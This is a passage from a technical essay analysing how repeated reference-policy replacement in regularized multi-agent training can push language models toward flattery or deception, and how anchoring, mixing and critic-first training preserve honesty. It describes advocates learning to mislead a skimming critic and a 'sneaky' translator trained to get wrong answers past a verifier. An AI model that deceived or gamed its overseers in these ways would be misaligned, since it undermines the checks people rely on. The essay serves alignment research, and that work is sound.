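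If both models are honest with probability q after a replacement, honesty earns q and flattery earns 2(1 − q), so honesty leads by 3q − 2. The remainder is therefore

- 2(1 − q)(3q − 2)/τ for the honest equilibrium
- 2q(2 − 3q)/τ for the flattering equilibrium

When q is below 2/3, the first is negative and the second is positive, so the chain can move away from the honest equilibrium and toward the flattering one. With τ = 1 and a shared start of 0.60, one replacement lowers honesty to 0.41. The divergence from the honest equilibrium rises from 1.02 to 1.79, while that from the flattering equilibrium falls from 1.83 to 1.05.

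### The start decides everything

When both models start with the same probability of honesty, each replacement adds (3q − 2)/τ to the log-odds of honesty, where q is the new probability. At 2/3 nothing changes. Above it honesty grows at every step, and below it honesty shrinks. These are numerical solutions for τ = 1:

| Replacements | Start at 0.70 | Start at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
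| 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | Below 0.001 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, honesty and dishonesty both survive if each belongs to an equilibrium. In this game, which is not zero-sum, flattery disappears completely if the start is 0.67, and honesty disappears completely if it is 0.66.

If the payoff for mutual flattery is b times the payoff for mutual honesty, the models must start with a probability of honesty above b/(1 + b) to end up honest. A starting probability of 0.90 is therefore enough only if b is less than 9. In a zero-sum game, any fixed advantage for dishonesty eventually makes the models dishonest, whereas here flattery has an advantage only if the partner flatters often enough.

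The two models may also start at different levels. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. If p and q are the two models' probabilities of honesty and τ is very large, the ratio of p²(1 − p) to q²(1 − q) stays constant along the chain. The boundary between the two basins is then the curve

p² + pq + q² = p + q

A model that starts at 0.90 can bring its partner to honesty if the partner starts above about 0.35. The honest basin covers about 26% of possible starting pairs.

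In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues measured basins directly in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each has a safer alternative. From a grid of 441 starting points, ordinary policy-gradient learning reached cooperation 27.0% of the time. Updates that account for a player's effect on its partner's future learning raised this to 42.6%. The learning rule can therefore move the basin boundary, so the outcome depends on the rule as well as the starting point. However, the gain was fragile when neural networks replaced the probability tables.

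### When the regularized game has several solutions

In a zero-sum game, the penalty always leaves exactly one regularized fixed point. In the coordination game, it does so for every pair of references only if τ is above 0.75. If the probability that a model's partner is honest rises by a small amount ε, the model's own log-odds of honesty rise by 3ε/τ, which raises its probability of honesty by at most 3ε/(4τ). When τ is above 0.75, each model's response is smaller than the change that caused it, so there can't be two different fixed points.

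With a smaller τ, the regularized game can have several solutions, and the starting policy can determine which one the models reach. With τ = 0.3 and a shared reference of 0.70, there are three solutions, with honesty at 0.98, 0.64 and 0.003. If the models start at the reference and repeatedly make their best penalized reply to each other, they reach 0.98. If they start from the uniform policy instead, they reach 0.003, even though the reference is mostly honest. Once that solution becomes the next reference, the following game has only a flattering solution, so the honesty of the original reference is lost.

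At this τ, any shared reference between about 0.46 and 0.97 gives more than one solution. Lowering τ brings a zero-sum chain closer to a predictable limit, but here it makes the result depend partly on which solution the solver returns.

Other work on regularized games also needs conditions for uniqueness. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2022) gives a sufficient condition on the players' costs. *DICE* (2026), on coordination among several language models, uses a constant that measures how strongly the players' payoffs are coupled.

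*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a model that scores its reasoning, in a game that isn't zero-sum. It shows that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference makes each player's objective strongly concave in that player's own policy. The coordination game has this property for every positive τ but still has three solutions at τ = 0.3. Convergence to a unique equilibrium needs strong monotonicity, a stronger condition on the players jointly, which the paper's convergence theorem also uses.

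### Older theories in which a prior selects the equilibrium

Long before anyone trained models this way, economists faced the same problem of which equilibrium rational players should expect when a game has several. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the tracing procedure, which begins with a prior, a shared guess about how each player will behave. At stage t, a player's payoff is (1 − t) times what it would earn against the prior, plus t times what it earns against the others' actual policies. At t = 0, each player plays a best response to the prior. The procedure follows the equilibrium as t rises to 1, where the payoffs are those of the original game. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) describes the general idea as a path from a game with one obvious solution to the game of interest.

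With a shared prior, the tracing procedure has the same 2/3 threshold as the chain. With different priors the two can disagree. Suppose the first model starts at 0.90 and the second at 0.50:

- Under the tracing procedure, the first model initially flatters, because it expects its partner to be honest only half the time. The second is honest, because it expects honesty from the first. As t rises, each has more reason to match the other. The second gives way first, at t = 0.26, and both end up flattering.
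- Under the chain with τ = 1, one replacement raises the second model's honesty to 0.67, just above the threshold, while the first stays at 0.90. Both then become fully honest.

The difference comes from how each method uses the starting policy. In the tracing procedure, the prior about a player affects only that player's partner. In the chain, a model's reference also slows changes to the model itself, so the first model stays honest long enough for its partner to adapt.

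Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium is closer to the chain. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) defines its standard form, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/δ), given that the others do the same. This is the regularized fixed point with a uniform reference and τ = δ. The quantal response path starts at the uniform policy, where δ is infinite, and follows the solution as δ falls to zero, without ever replacing the reference. In the coordination game, it leads from 0.5 to complete flattery. The same kind of path started from 0.90 and 0.50 ends in honesty, as the chain does.

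A uniform reference can also destroy an existing honest convention. For small δ, the coordination game has an honest solution as well as the flattering one, but the honest solution disappears at about δ = 0.32. If a developer temporarily raises δ above that level to encourage exploration, the models switch to flattery and stay there after δ is lowered again. Leonardos and Piliouras show that such jumps occur more widely. The outcome then depends on the whole history of δ, and a period of exploration can improve or worsen the players' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

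The form of the penalty also affects which outcome is selected. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) study a path that starts at the uniform policy and rewards each player for the sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with the two arguments swapped. For two players who get a payoff only when their actions match, they prove that the path selects the outcome with the largest sum of square-rooted payoffs. If honesty gives each player 3, while flattery gives one player 8 and the other 0.25, the sums are 3.46 and 3.33, so the path selects honesty even though flattery has the higher total payoff. With three or more players, the square-root rule can fail.

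### Diplomacy agents and human conventions

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, shows how conventions arise in practice. All players move at once, and an attack often needs support from another player's unit. The support order must match the attack exactly, so players who expect different moves fail to cooperate. These experiments used the "no-press" version, which allows no discussion. The game is zero-sum overall, but the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't hold with seven players.

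*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%. In the seven-player version, one copy of an agent played six copies of another, so an agent that played as well as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
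|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent trained from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent trained from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random seeds. Each did badly among copies of the other, and weak play can't easily explain both results. The runs had probably settled on different conventions, as the paper suggests.

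The human-start agent did well among human-like players and badly among DORAs, which fits the same explanation. But it didn't rely on its start alone, because the researchers kept using the original human policy to propose moves throughout training and stopped training early.

A later agent, Diplodocus, had a stronger tie to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, penalised its KL divergence from a policy that imitates human players. They adapted the penalty from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and kept the human policy fixed for all of training. They then tested several agents in games against a varied population of other agents:

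| Agent | Use of human data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, two versions | Permanent penalty for leaving human play | 28% and 29% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, human policy keeps proposing moves in training | 20% |
| DNVI | Human start only | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

A human start on its own added only two points, and each score has a standard error of one point. The agents with a permanent penalty did about twice as well. They also used a different search method, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

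A separate test measured how well each agent predicted human moves in about 630 games held out from training. DNVI started from human play but moved away from it during training, while the Diplodocus version with the stronger penalty kept its accuracy high. DNVI had no penalty, so its drift is evidence about the effect of a human start alone, not about replacing the reference.

The advantage also held in games with people. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six humans, the two Diplodocus versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, compared with 13% for DORA.

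### Anchoring a language model to find true answers

Language models can settle on false conventions in the same way. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) set up a game between two uses of one model, a generator and a discriminator. A coin flip determines whether the generator is asked for a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which kind was asked for. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the guess is right.

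The players can win this game by agreeing on true answers or on false ones. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect". If the discriminator labels the answers the same way, both always win and neither can do better by changing its policy. To avoid such equilibria, Jacob, Shen and colleagues penalised both players' KL divergence from their initial policies, which came from the language model. These reference policies stayed fixed for all 5,000 iterations.

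On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 47.3% when it ranked answers by their probability. Ranking by the initial discriminator scored 42.7%, and ranking by the final discriminator scored 58.3%. The two imperfect starting policies evidently contained different information about which answers were correct.

On TruthfulQA, the same model improved by only about one point. On HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a 13-billion-parameter model's initial discriminator scored 69.2%, but the game reduced this to 61.1%. With a stronger penalty on the discriminator and a weaker one on the generator, the score rose to 70.6%. The initial generator's ranking had scored about 58%, so it helped to keep the better policy closer to its starting point than the worse one.

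Replacing the references would make the outcome depend more on the starting references. In a simplified consensus game with one true and one false answer, suppose the generator initially matches the truth with probability g under either instruction, and the discriminator labels either answer correctly with probability d. If τ is large enough for every step to have one solution, the same kind of calculation as in the coordination game shows that the chain ends in complete agreement on the true answer when g + d > 1 and on the false answer when g + d < 1. With g = 0.40 and d = 0.70, the players would end with the true answer. With g = 0.40 and d = 0.55, both would become certain of the false answer. A fixed reference can also favour the false answer in that case, but its penalty stops the players from becoming certain of it.

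### Successors that move or restart the reference

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, came closer to using a moving reference. They replaced the single discriminator with several models that judge the same answers and score one another. Each update penalises distance from the model's previous policy, much as in the chain, but calculates payoffs using the other models' old policies.

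The scoring rule divides the questions into two groups. For each group it builds a table of how often two models gave each combination of labels, and both models' score is the product of the two tables' determinants. This is meant to reward informative reports, since a model that labels at random scores zero on average. But a model that swaps "correct" and "incorrect" on every question reverses the sign of both determinants, so it gets the same score as if it had labeled truthfully.

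The theorem on convergence to truthful reports therefore depends on where the models start. It assumes that payoffs are concave near a truthful policy, and the method keeps the models near that policy, for example by starting from a model already fine-tuned to be truthful. In the experiments, a majority vote of the judges scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 77.5% for the consensus-game method with the same models. The runs lasted only ten iterations, and the paper doesn't compare moving references with fixed ones.

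Prover-verifier games train one model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover's job between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The same translator also plays a "sneaky" role, in which its goal is to make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

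The translator and the verifier restart from their base models in each training round, so drift in their weights can't build up from round to round. Only data carries over, as the verifier trains on the translators' outputs from all earlier rounds, with each round counting twice as much as the one before. After training, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while an ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%.

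In theory, this game shouldn't need an honest start. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its policy first, every equilibrium has a translator that keeps the solver's answer and a verifier that accepts its correct solutions and no incorrect ones. Other generator-verifier methods have weaker guarantees. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026), which also uses a KL penalty, gives necessary conditions for a local equilibrium of the regularized game. In the coordination game, full honesty and full flattery would both meet local conditions of this kind, so a developer can't use them to predict which of the two a given start will reach.

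## How can the influence of the first reference be kept on purpose?

In the plain chain, the advocate keeps everything it earned against a weak critic. The table compares several changes to the method that limit this, using the toy game with τ = 1 and an advocate who starts honest with probability 0.90. The critic initially checks half the time, except in the last row.

| Method | Final honesty | Final skimming |
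|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 0.517 | 0 |
| Never replace either reference | 0.850 | 0.463 |
| Mix a shrinking share of the first references into each new pair | 0.900 | 0 |
| Replace only the critic's reference | 0.900 | 0 |
| Train the critic to check 95% of the time, then run the chain | 0.858 | 0 |

### Never replacing the reference

Keeping the first reference permanently preserves its influence, but play stops short of equilibrium. At the regularized fixed point, no switch can raise a player's penalised payoff, so switching to an action with probability p under the first reference can raise the actual payoff by at most τ log(1/p). If the references are uniform and the two players have A and B actions, their possible gains add up to at most τ(log A + log B), a bound that *The Harder Path* (2026) also uses. With a hundred actions each and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.92, which is almost uninformative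 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

A smaller τ tightens the bound, and letting the weight fall to zero would select the exact KL projection. But learning algorithms tend to cycle when the penalty is weak.

Mixing offers a way around the cycling. Suppose each new reference keeps a constant share α of the first one, measured in log-probabilities:

log x(k+1) = (1 − α) log x(k) + α log x(0) + A y(k+1)/τ + constant

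Once the policy stops changing, this becomes log x = log x(0) + Ay/(ατ) + constant, which is the solution for a permanent reference with weight ατ. A share of 0.1 with τ = 1 therefore ends at the same policies as a permanent reference with weight 0.1, where the toy advocate is honest with probability 0.775 and the critic skims 10% of the time. Each round still uses the full penalty of τ = 1 to keep it stable.

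Nan and colleagues prove that such updates converge in preference games. If the step size is small enough, each update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the current policy by at most 1 − ηβ, where ηβ is the share of the first reference. The same bound, with 1 − α in place of 1 − ηβ, holds for exact replacements in a zero-sum game for every τ, because the payoff terms cancel as they did in the convergence proof. If the share is 0.1, the divergence at least halves every seven replacements.

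### Mixing in a shrinking share

To reach an exact equilibrium, the share has to shrink to zero. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, use such a rule with a squared-distance penalty. If σ₁ is the first reference and σₖ the current one, the penalty pulls the players towards

(kσₖ + σ₁)/(k + 1)

instead of towards σₖ alone. The share of the first reference falls from a third to a quarter to a fifth, and so on.

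The change was meant to speed up convergence. With exact payoffs, the remaining incentive to deviate shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of learning updates, compared with 1/√T for the group's earlier method. With noisy payoffs, the rate improves from 1/T^(1/10) to 1/T^(1/7). Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound on this incentive under noise still takes 128 times as many updates, down from 1,024 times with the earlier method.

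Abe and colleagues bound only the distance from equilibrium play and do not identify which equilibrium the method reaches. Their experiments don't show which one it reaches either, because they start from uniform policies and plot only the incentive to deviate and the players' regret. But the answer follows from a much older method.

Halpern iteration, which dates from 1967, looks for a point that a map T leaves unchanged. It repeatedly applies T and moves the result part of the way back to a fixed anchor u:

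x(k+1) = αₖ u + (1 − αₖ) T(x(k))

Suppose T never increases the distance between two points, and the weights αₖ shrink steadily to zero while their sum is infinite. If T has at least one fixed point, the iteration converges to the fixed point closest to u. *Formalization of Two Fixed-Point Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof.

The link to the rule of Abe and colleagues takes three steps.

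1. Assume that each round is solved exactly, and let T(s) be the regularized fixed point for a reference s. Write ŝₖ for the mixture (kσₖ + σ₁)/(k + 1). Then σₖ₊₁ = T(ŝₖ).

2. The next mixture is therefore σ₁/(k + 2) + (1 − 1/(k + 2)) T(ŝₖ). This is Halpern iteration with anchor σ₁ and weight 1/(k + 2).

3. With a squared-distance penalty, T never increases distances in a zero-sum game, and the points it leaves unchanged are exactly the Nash equilibria. Halpern's theorem then gives the limit as the equilibrium closest to the first reference in straight-line distance.

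Solving the rounds inexactly doesn't change this conclusion. Because T never enlarges an error, the total deviation is at most the sum of the errors from each round. In a run with K rounds, Abe and colleagues' schedule keeps each error to about 1/K³, so the total is about 1/K². Their noisy schedule achieves nearly the same on average.

Mixing also works with the KL penalty in the toy game. The table shows the advocate's honesty with and without mixing under each penalty. The squared-distance penalty is half the squared distance, and τ = 1 for KL.

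| Replacements | Squared distance, plain | Squared distance, mixed | KL, plain | KL, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 5 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.801 | 0.528 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.86 |
| Limit | 0.632 | 0.900 | 0.517 | 0.900 |

With mixing, honesty still falls at first, to a low of about 0.66 under the squared-distance penalty and 0.67 under KL, and then recovers. Stopping early would therefore lose much of the benefit.

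The recovery happens because old payoffs fade. Let ℓⱼ be the payoff lead of misleading over honesty at replacement j. In the plain KL chain, the log-odds of misleading after K replacements are the starting log-odds plus Σ ℓⱼ/τ. With mixing, they are

starting log-odds + (1/τ) Σ ℓⱼ (j + 1)/(K + 1)

The starting odds keep their full weight, but the weight of each payoff shrinks towards zero as K grows. In the toy game, the critic's skimming falls exponentially, so the whole sum goes to zero and the advocate returns to 0.90.

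Mixing in the first reference with a fading share doesn't protect honesty if deception always earns a higher reward, because each replacement adds to deception's advantage. In the earlier single-agent example, with a bonus of 0.01 for deception and τ = 0.1, deception overtook honesty at the 18th replacement. A fading share only delays this to the 34th. A constant share of 0.1 would hold the odds at about 2.2 to 1 in favour of honesty.

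The share must not shrink too quickly either. *Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters* (2025) gives an example in which the weights have a finite sum and the iteration converges to a solution other than the closest one. In the toy game, once the critic always checks, each replacement closes a fraction αₖ of the remaining gap to 0.90. If αₖ were 1/k² from the fifth replacement on, those replacements together would close only a fifth of the gap.

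According to *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (2026), suitable weights keep the distance between x(k) and T(x(k)) below 2/(k + 1) times the initial distance to a solution, and no deterministic method that only evaluates T has a better worst-case guarantee.

### Returning to the start by projection

Solodov and Svaiter (2000), in *Forcing strong convergence of proximal point iterations in a Hilbert space*, reach the closest solution in another way. They use each new solution to rule out places where equilibria can't be, then return to the point nearest the start among those that remain. A close variant, which Reich and Sabach (2010), in *Two Strong Convergence Theorems for a Proximal Method in Reflexive Banach Spaces*, describe for squared distance, has four steps:

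1. Solve the regularized game with the current reference xₙ, and call the solution yₙ.
2. Keep only the points that are at least as close to yₙ as to xₙ. Every equilibrium meets this condition, because a replacement never moves away from an equilibrium.
3. Of these, keep only the points z with (x₀ − xₙ) · (z − xₙ) ≤ 0. This removes the side of xₙ that faces the first reference x₀, which earlier rounds have already ruled out.
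4. Make the remaining point closest to x₀ the next reference.

The sequence converges to the equilibrium closest to x₀. Each reference is at least as far from x₀ as the previous one, but never farther than that equilibrium. Halpern iteration doesn't have this limit, which is why honesty could fall to 0.66 in a game where honesty is 0.90 at the closest equilibrium.

The projection takes little computation when the policy is a list of numbers, since Solodov and Svaiter's method solves at most two linear equations in two unknowns. It would be much harder for a language model, because the new reference would be a policy over all possible answers and a network would have to be fitted to it. Mixing is more practical for language models. A program can average two models' log-probabilities token by token, although this requires both models in memory and is not exactly the same as averaging over whole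 answers.

### Is there a version for KL divergence?

The closest equilibrium depends on the choice of distance. In the game with two tricks, if an advocate starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the closest equilibrium has an honesty of 0.94 under KL divergence and 0.90 under straight-line distance.

Mathematicians have extended both methods to Bregman distances, the family that includes KL. *Halpern-Mann's iterations for Bregman strongly nonexpansive mappings in reflexive Banach spaces* (Zhu and Chang, 2013) proves that a Halpern-type iteration converges to the Bregman projection of its anchor. With KL, this update would average log-probabilities, as in the mixed KL chain above. Reich and Sabach prove the same result for the projection method, allowing for computational errors.

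However, both theorems assume a distance built from a function that is finite and smooth on the whole space. KL does not meet this condition, because its function, Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, is defined only for non-negative numbers and its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. *Construction of Best Bregman Approximations in Reflexive Banach Spaces* (Bauschke and Combettes, 2002) covers KL for projecting onto sets that are already known, but for the class of problems that includes games, it too assumes a function defined everywhere.

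Combettes and Nguyen drop that assumption in *Solving Composite Monotone Inclusions in Reflexive Banach Spaces*, but they require a solution in the interior of the function's domain. For KL, this means an equilibrium in which both players use every action. Such a game has no abandoned replies, so the plain chain already reaches the KL projection. In the toy game, the plain chain does not reach it, and the condition fails because the critic never skims in equilibrium. The direct calculation above shows that KL mixing still works there, but none of these theorems proves this for zero-sum games in general.

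### Limiting how far the reference may move

A simpler approach allows replacements only while the reference stays close to the first model. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They trained it with a version of DPO and copied the current model into the reference at regular intervals. When the reference's estimated divergence from the original model passed a threshold, they froze the reference but let the model being trained keep changing.

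The table gives the percentage of images that scored higher than the original model's, averaged over five automatic scorers.

| Rule for the reference | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the original permanently | 69.4 |
| Replace, then freeze at the threshold | 76.8 |
| Return to the original at the threshold | 69.6 |

Without a threshold, frequent replacement made the model degenerate until it no longer produced plausible images. With a permanent reference, making the penalty five times weaker raised the score only to 69.5. Moving the reference a limited amount therefore helped, at least by these scorers, which measure image quality and not honesty.

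A developer who checks each new reference before accepting it can easily calculate the guarantee for honesty. If the first reference is honest with probability 0.90, a KL limit of 0.01 keeps every later reference at 0.855 or above, and a limit of 0.1 keeps it at 0.743 or above. Kang and colleagues freeze the reference only after it has crossed the threshold, so it can end up well past it. The trained policy can also move beyond the frozen reference, as it can with any permanent reference.

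In the toy game with τ = 1, a limit of 0.1 on the advocate's reference would allow 0.850 and 0.790 but not the next value, 0.726. If the critic's reference had no limit, the critic would keep learning until it always checked. Misleading would then have no advantage, and the advocate would settle at 0.790.

Harmless learning also counts against such a limit. In the first single-agent example, dropping the useless answer gives a divergence of 0.357 even though the odds of honesty over deception never change. A developer could avoid this problem by measuring the divergence only between honest and dishonest answers on a set of test questions, but the guarantee would then cover only questions like those.

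### Training the critic first

In the toy game, the honesty floor is the advocate's starting honesty times the critic's starting probability of checking. With a starting honesty of 0.9, raising the probability of checking from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the floor from 0.45 to 0.855, and no value of τ can bring the limit below that.

The improvement comes from the path term. With τ = 1, the better critic skims only about 0.40 times over the whole chain, compared with 2.13 before. The advocate therefore gains less from misleading it and ends at 0.858 instead of 0.517.

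The developer can train the critic by replacing only its reference and keeping the advocate's fixed. The toy advocate meanwhile misleads between 10% and 15% of the time, which trains the critic to check. With τ = 1, the critic's checking reaches 95% after 25 replacements. The developer can then start replacing both references or continue with the critic's alone. If only the critic's reference is replaced, the critic approaches perfect checking and the advocate's honesty returns to 0.90. This result is an equilibrium only because the toy game lets the advocate stay at its first reference. In matching pennies, a fixed and biased reference would keep play away from equilibrium.

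A critic learns slowly from a very honest advocate. If the advocate starts at 0.99, the critic rarely sees a misleading answer and needs about ten times as many replacements to reach 95%. Against a fixed opponent that misleads half the time, the critic would need only six. A developer could therefore train the critic against a deliberately dishonest model, like the "sneaky" role in Kim and Lee's prover-verifier game, and keep the honest advocate out of this phase.

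Training the critic first is not enough if the critic learns to catch crude lies but misses subtle ones. It is then still far from its equilibrium policy, and the advocate can still gain reward from subtle lies when its own reference starts to move. Training the critic first also can't help when misleading a perfect critic gets the advocate more reward than honesty.

### Does holding on also preserve errors and limit capability?

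The first reference contains mistakes as well as honest habits, and the methods that keep its influence treat both the same way. A method that reaches an equilibrium removes any action that gets less reward there than the alternatives, however common it was at the start. Mistakes, such as a false belief that the judge shares, stay if they get as much reward as correct answers. An advocate who misleads 10% of the time at the start of the toy game still does so at the end.

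The plain chain doesn't fix this, because it raises the same 10% to 48%. Improving the first reference is more effective. With a shrinking share, raising its honesty from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the final honesty by the same 0.09, but in the plain chain it raises the floor by only half as much.

The anchor also doesn't have to be the starting model. *Convergence rate of the Halpern iterations with possibly distinct anchor* (2026) proves tight convergence rates for the case where the two differ. A developer could start from the most capable model and anchor to the most honest one. If the anchor later turned out to be flawed, the developer could swap in a corrected one, and the limit would change accordingly. Later swaps take longer to work because the anchor's share keeps shrinking. In the toy game, a swap after a hundred replacements would need about a hundred more to have half its effect.

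The capability objection is strongest against a permanent reference. Suppose a question has only one correct answer, which earns 1 while all others earn 0, and that answer starts with a probability of one in a million. A permanent reference with weight 0.1 can multiply the correct answer's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises its probability to only about 2%. The plain chain with τ = 0.1 raises it to 99.8% after two replacements, and mixing with a shrinking share raises it to about 95%. A shrinking share therefore slows such learning but doesn't limit how far it can go.

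The ceiling also stops a small reward for dishonesty from taking over. A method that lets the model pursue every payoff difference to the end will also let it pursue one that favours dishonesty, so a developer who can't rule out such a reward has to accept some limit on what training can change.
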